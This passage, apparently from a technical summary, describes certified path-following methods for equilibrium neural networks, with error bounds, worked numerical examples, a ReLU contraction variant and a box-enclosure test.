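- B, a bound on how fast H changes with s
- H₂, a bound on how fast the derivative with respect to z changes with z.

Choose a radius r with KH₂r ≤ 1/4, small enough that the bounds hold within r of the solution. Divide the path into at least 2KB/r stages, with m corrections in each. The theorem guarantees that the computed state never switches to another solution and that its final error is at most

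2⁻ᵐr + 2δ,

where δ, at most r/8, limits the error of a single correction, including rounding.

For the network z = tanh(−2z + u), with u moving from 0 to 1, we can take K = B = 1 and H₂ = 3.08. A radius of 0.08 then requires 25 stages. For an error of at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one millionth, the paper's formula gives 22 corrections per stage, 550 in total. But this network has only one solution for each input, and a damped iteration in the same paper reaches the same accuracy in 22 steps.

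The paper proves that the total number of bit operations grows polynomially with the length of the network's description and the number of correct bits requested. This holds only if K, B, H₂ and similar quantities are polynomially bounded, and the user has to supply valid bounds. If a check fails or the budget runs out, the program returns "inconclusive".

This version requires a smooth activation such as tanh. A second version needs no derivatives and works with any solver whose steps are contractions. It covers ReLU networks under the Perron-Frobenius, monotone and measure conditions, but it is slow. For a contraction factor of 0.9 and a relative accuracy of 2⁻²⁰, the construction in the proof takes 123,200 solver steps, compared with about 150 for the original solver.

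Continuation is more useful when several solutions exist. The network z = tanh(2z + u) has up to three solutions for the same u. In one experiment, continuation followed a chosen branch of solutions through two folds, which are points where two solutions merge and the input has to reverse direction. It reached z = 0.788 at u = −0.51. A simpler method that moved the input steadily to the same value ended at z = −0.986. Both results had a residual of essentially zero.

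The proof assistant Lean has checked the quantitative core of the theory, but not the theorem that assembles a whole path automatically. The experiment used ordinary double precision without outward rounding, so the run was not certified.

The method does not bound the outputs over a box, since a single path covers almost none of a box with many dimensions. However, one of its components could be extended to boxes. To test whether an equation G(z) = 0 has a solution within r of a point c, measured by the largest coordinate, the paper picks a matrix R close to the inverse of the derivative of G. It then computes bounds

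Y ≥ ‖R G(c)‖ and q ≥ ‖I − R G′(z)‖ for every z within r of c.

If q ≤ 1/4 and Y ≤ r/8, there is exactly one solution within r of c, and it lies within Y/(1 − q) of c.

If the bounds Y and q hold for every input in a box, so does the conclusion. For z = tanh(−2z + u) with u in [0.49, 0.51], setting c = 0.1661, R = 0.34 and r = 0.028 gives Y below 0.0034 and q below 0.02. This proves the output stays in [0.1626, 0.1696], while the exact range is about [0.1628, 0.1695]. Unlike the self-mapping test, this test does not assume a unique solution, although it cannot rule out other solutions outside the radius. It also requires a continuous derivative, so it does not apply to ReLU units that switch on or off within the box.
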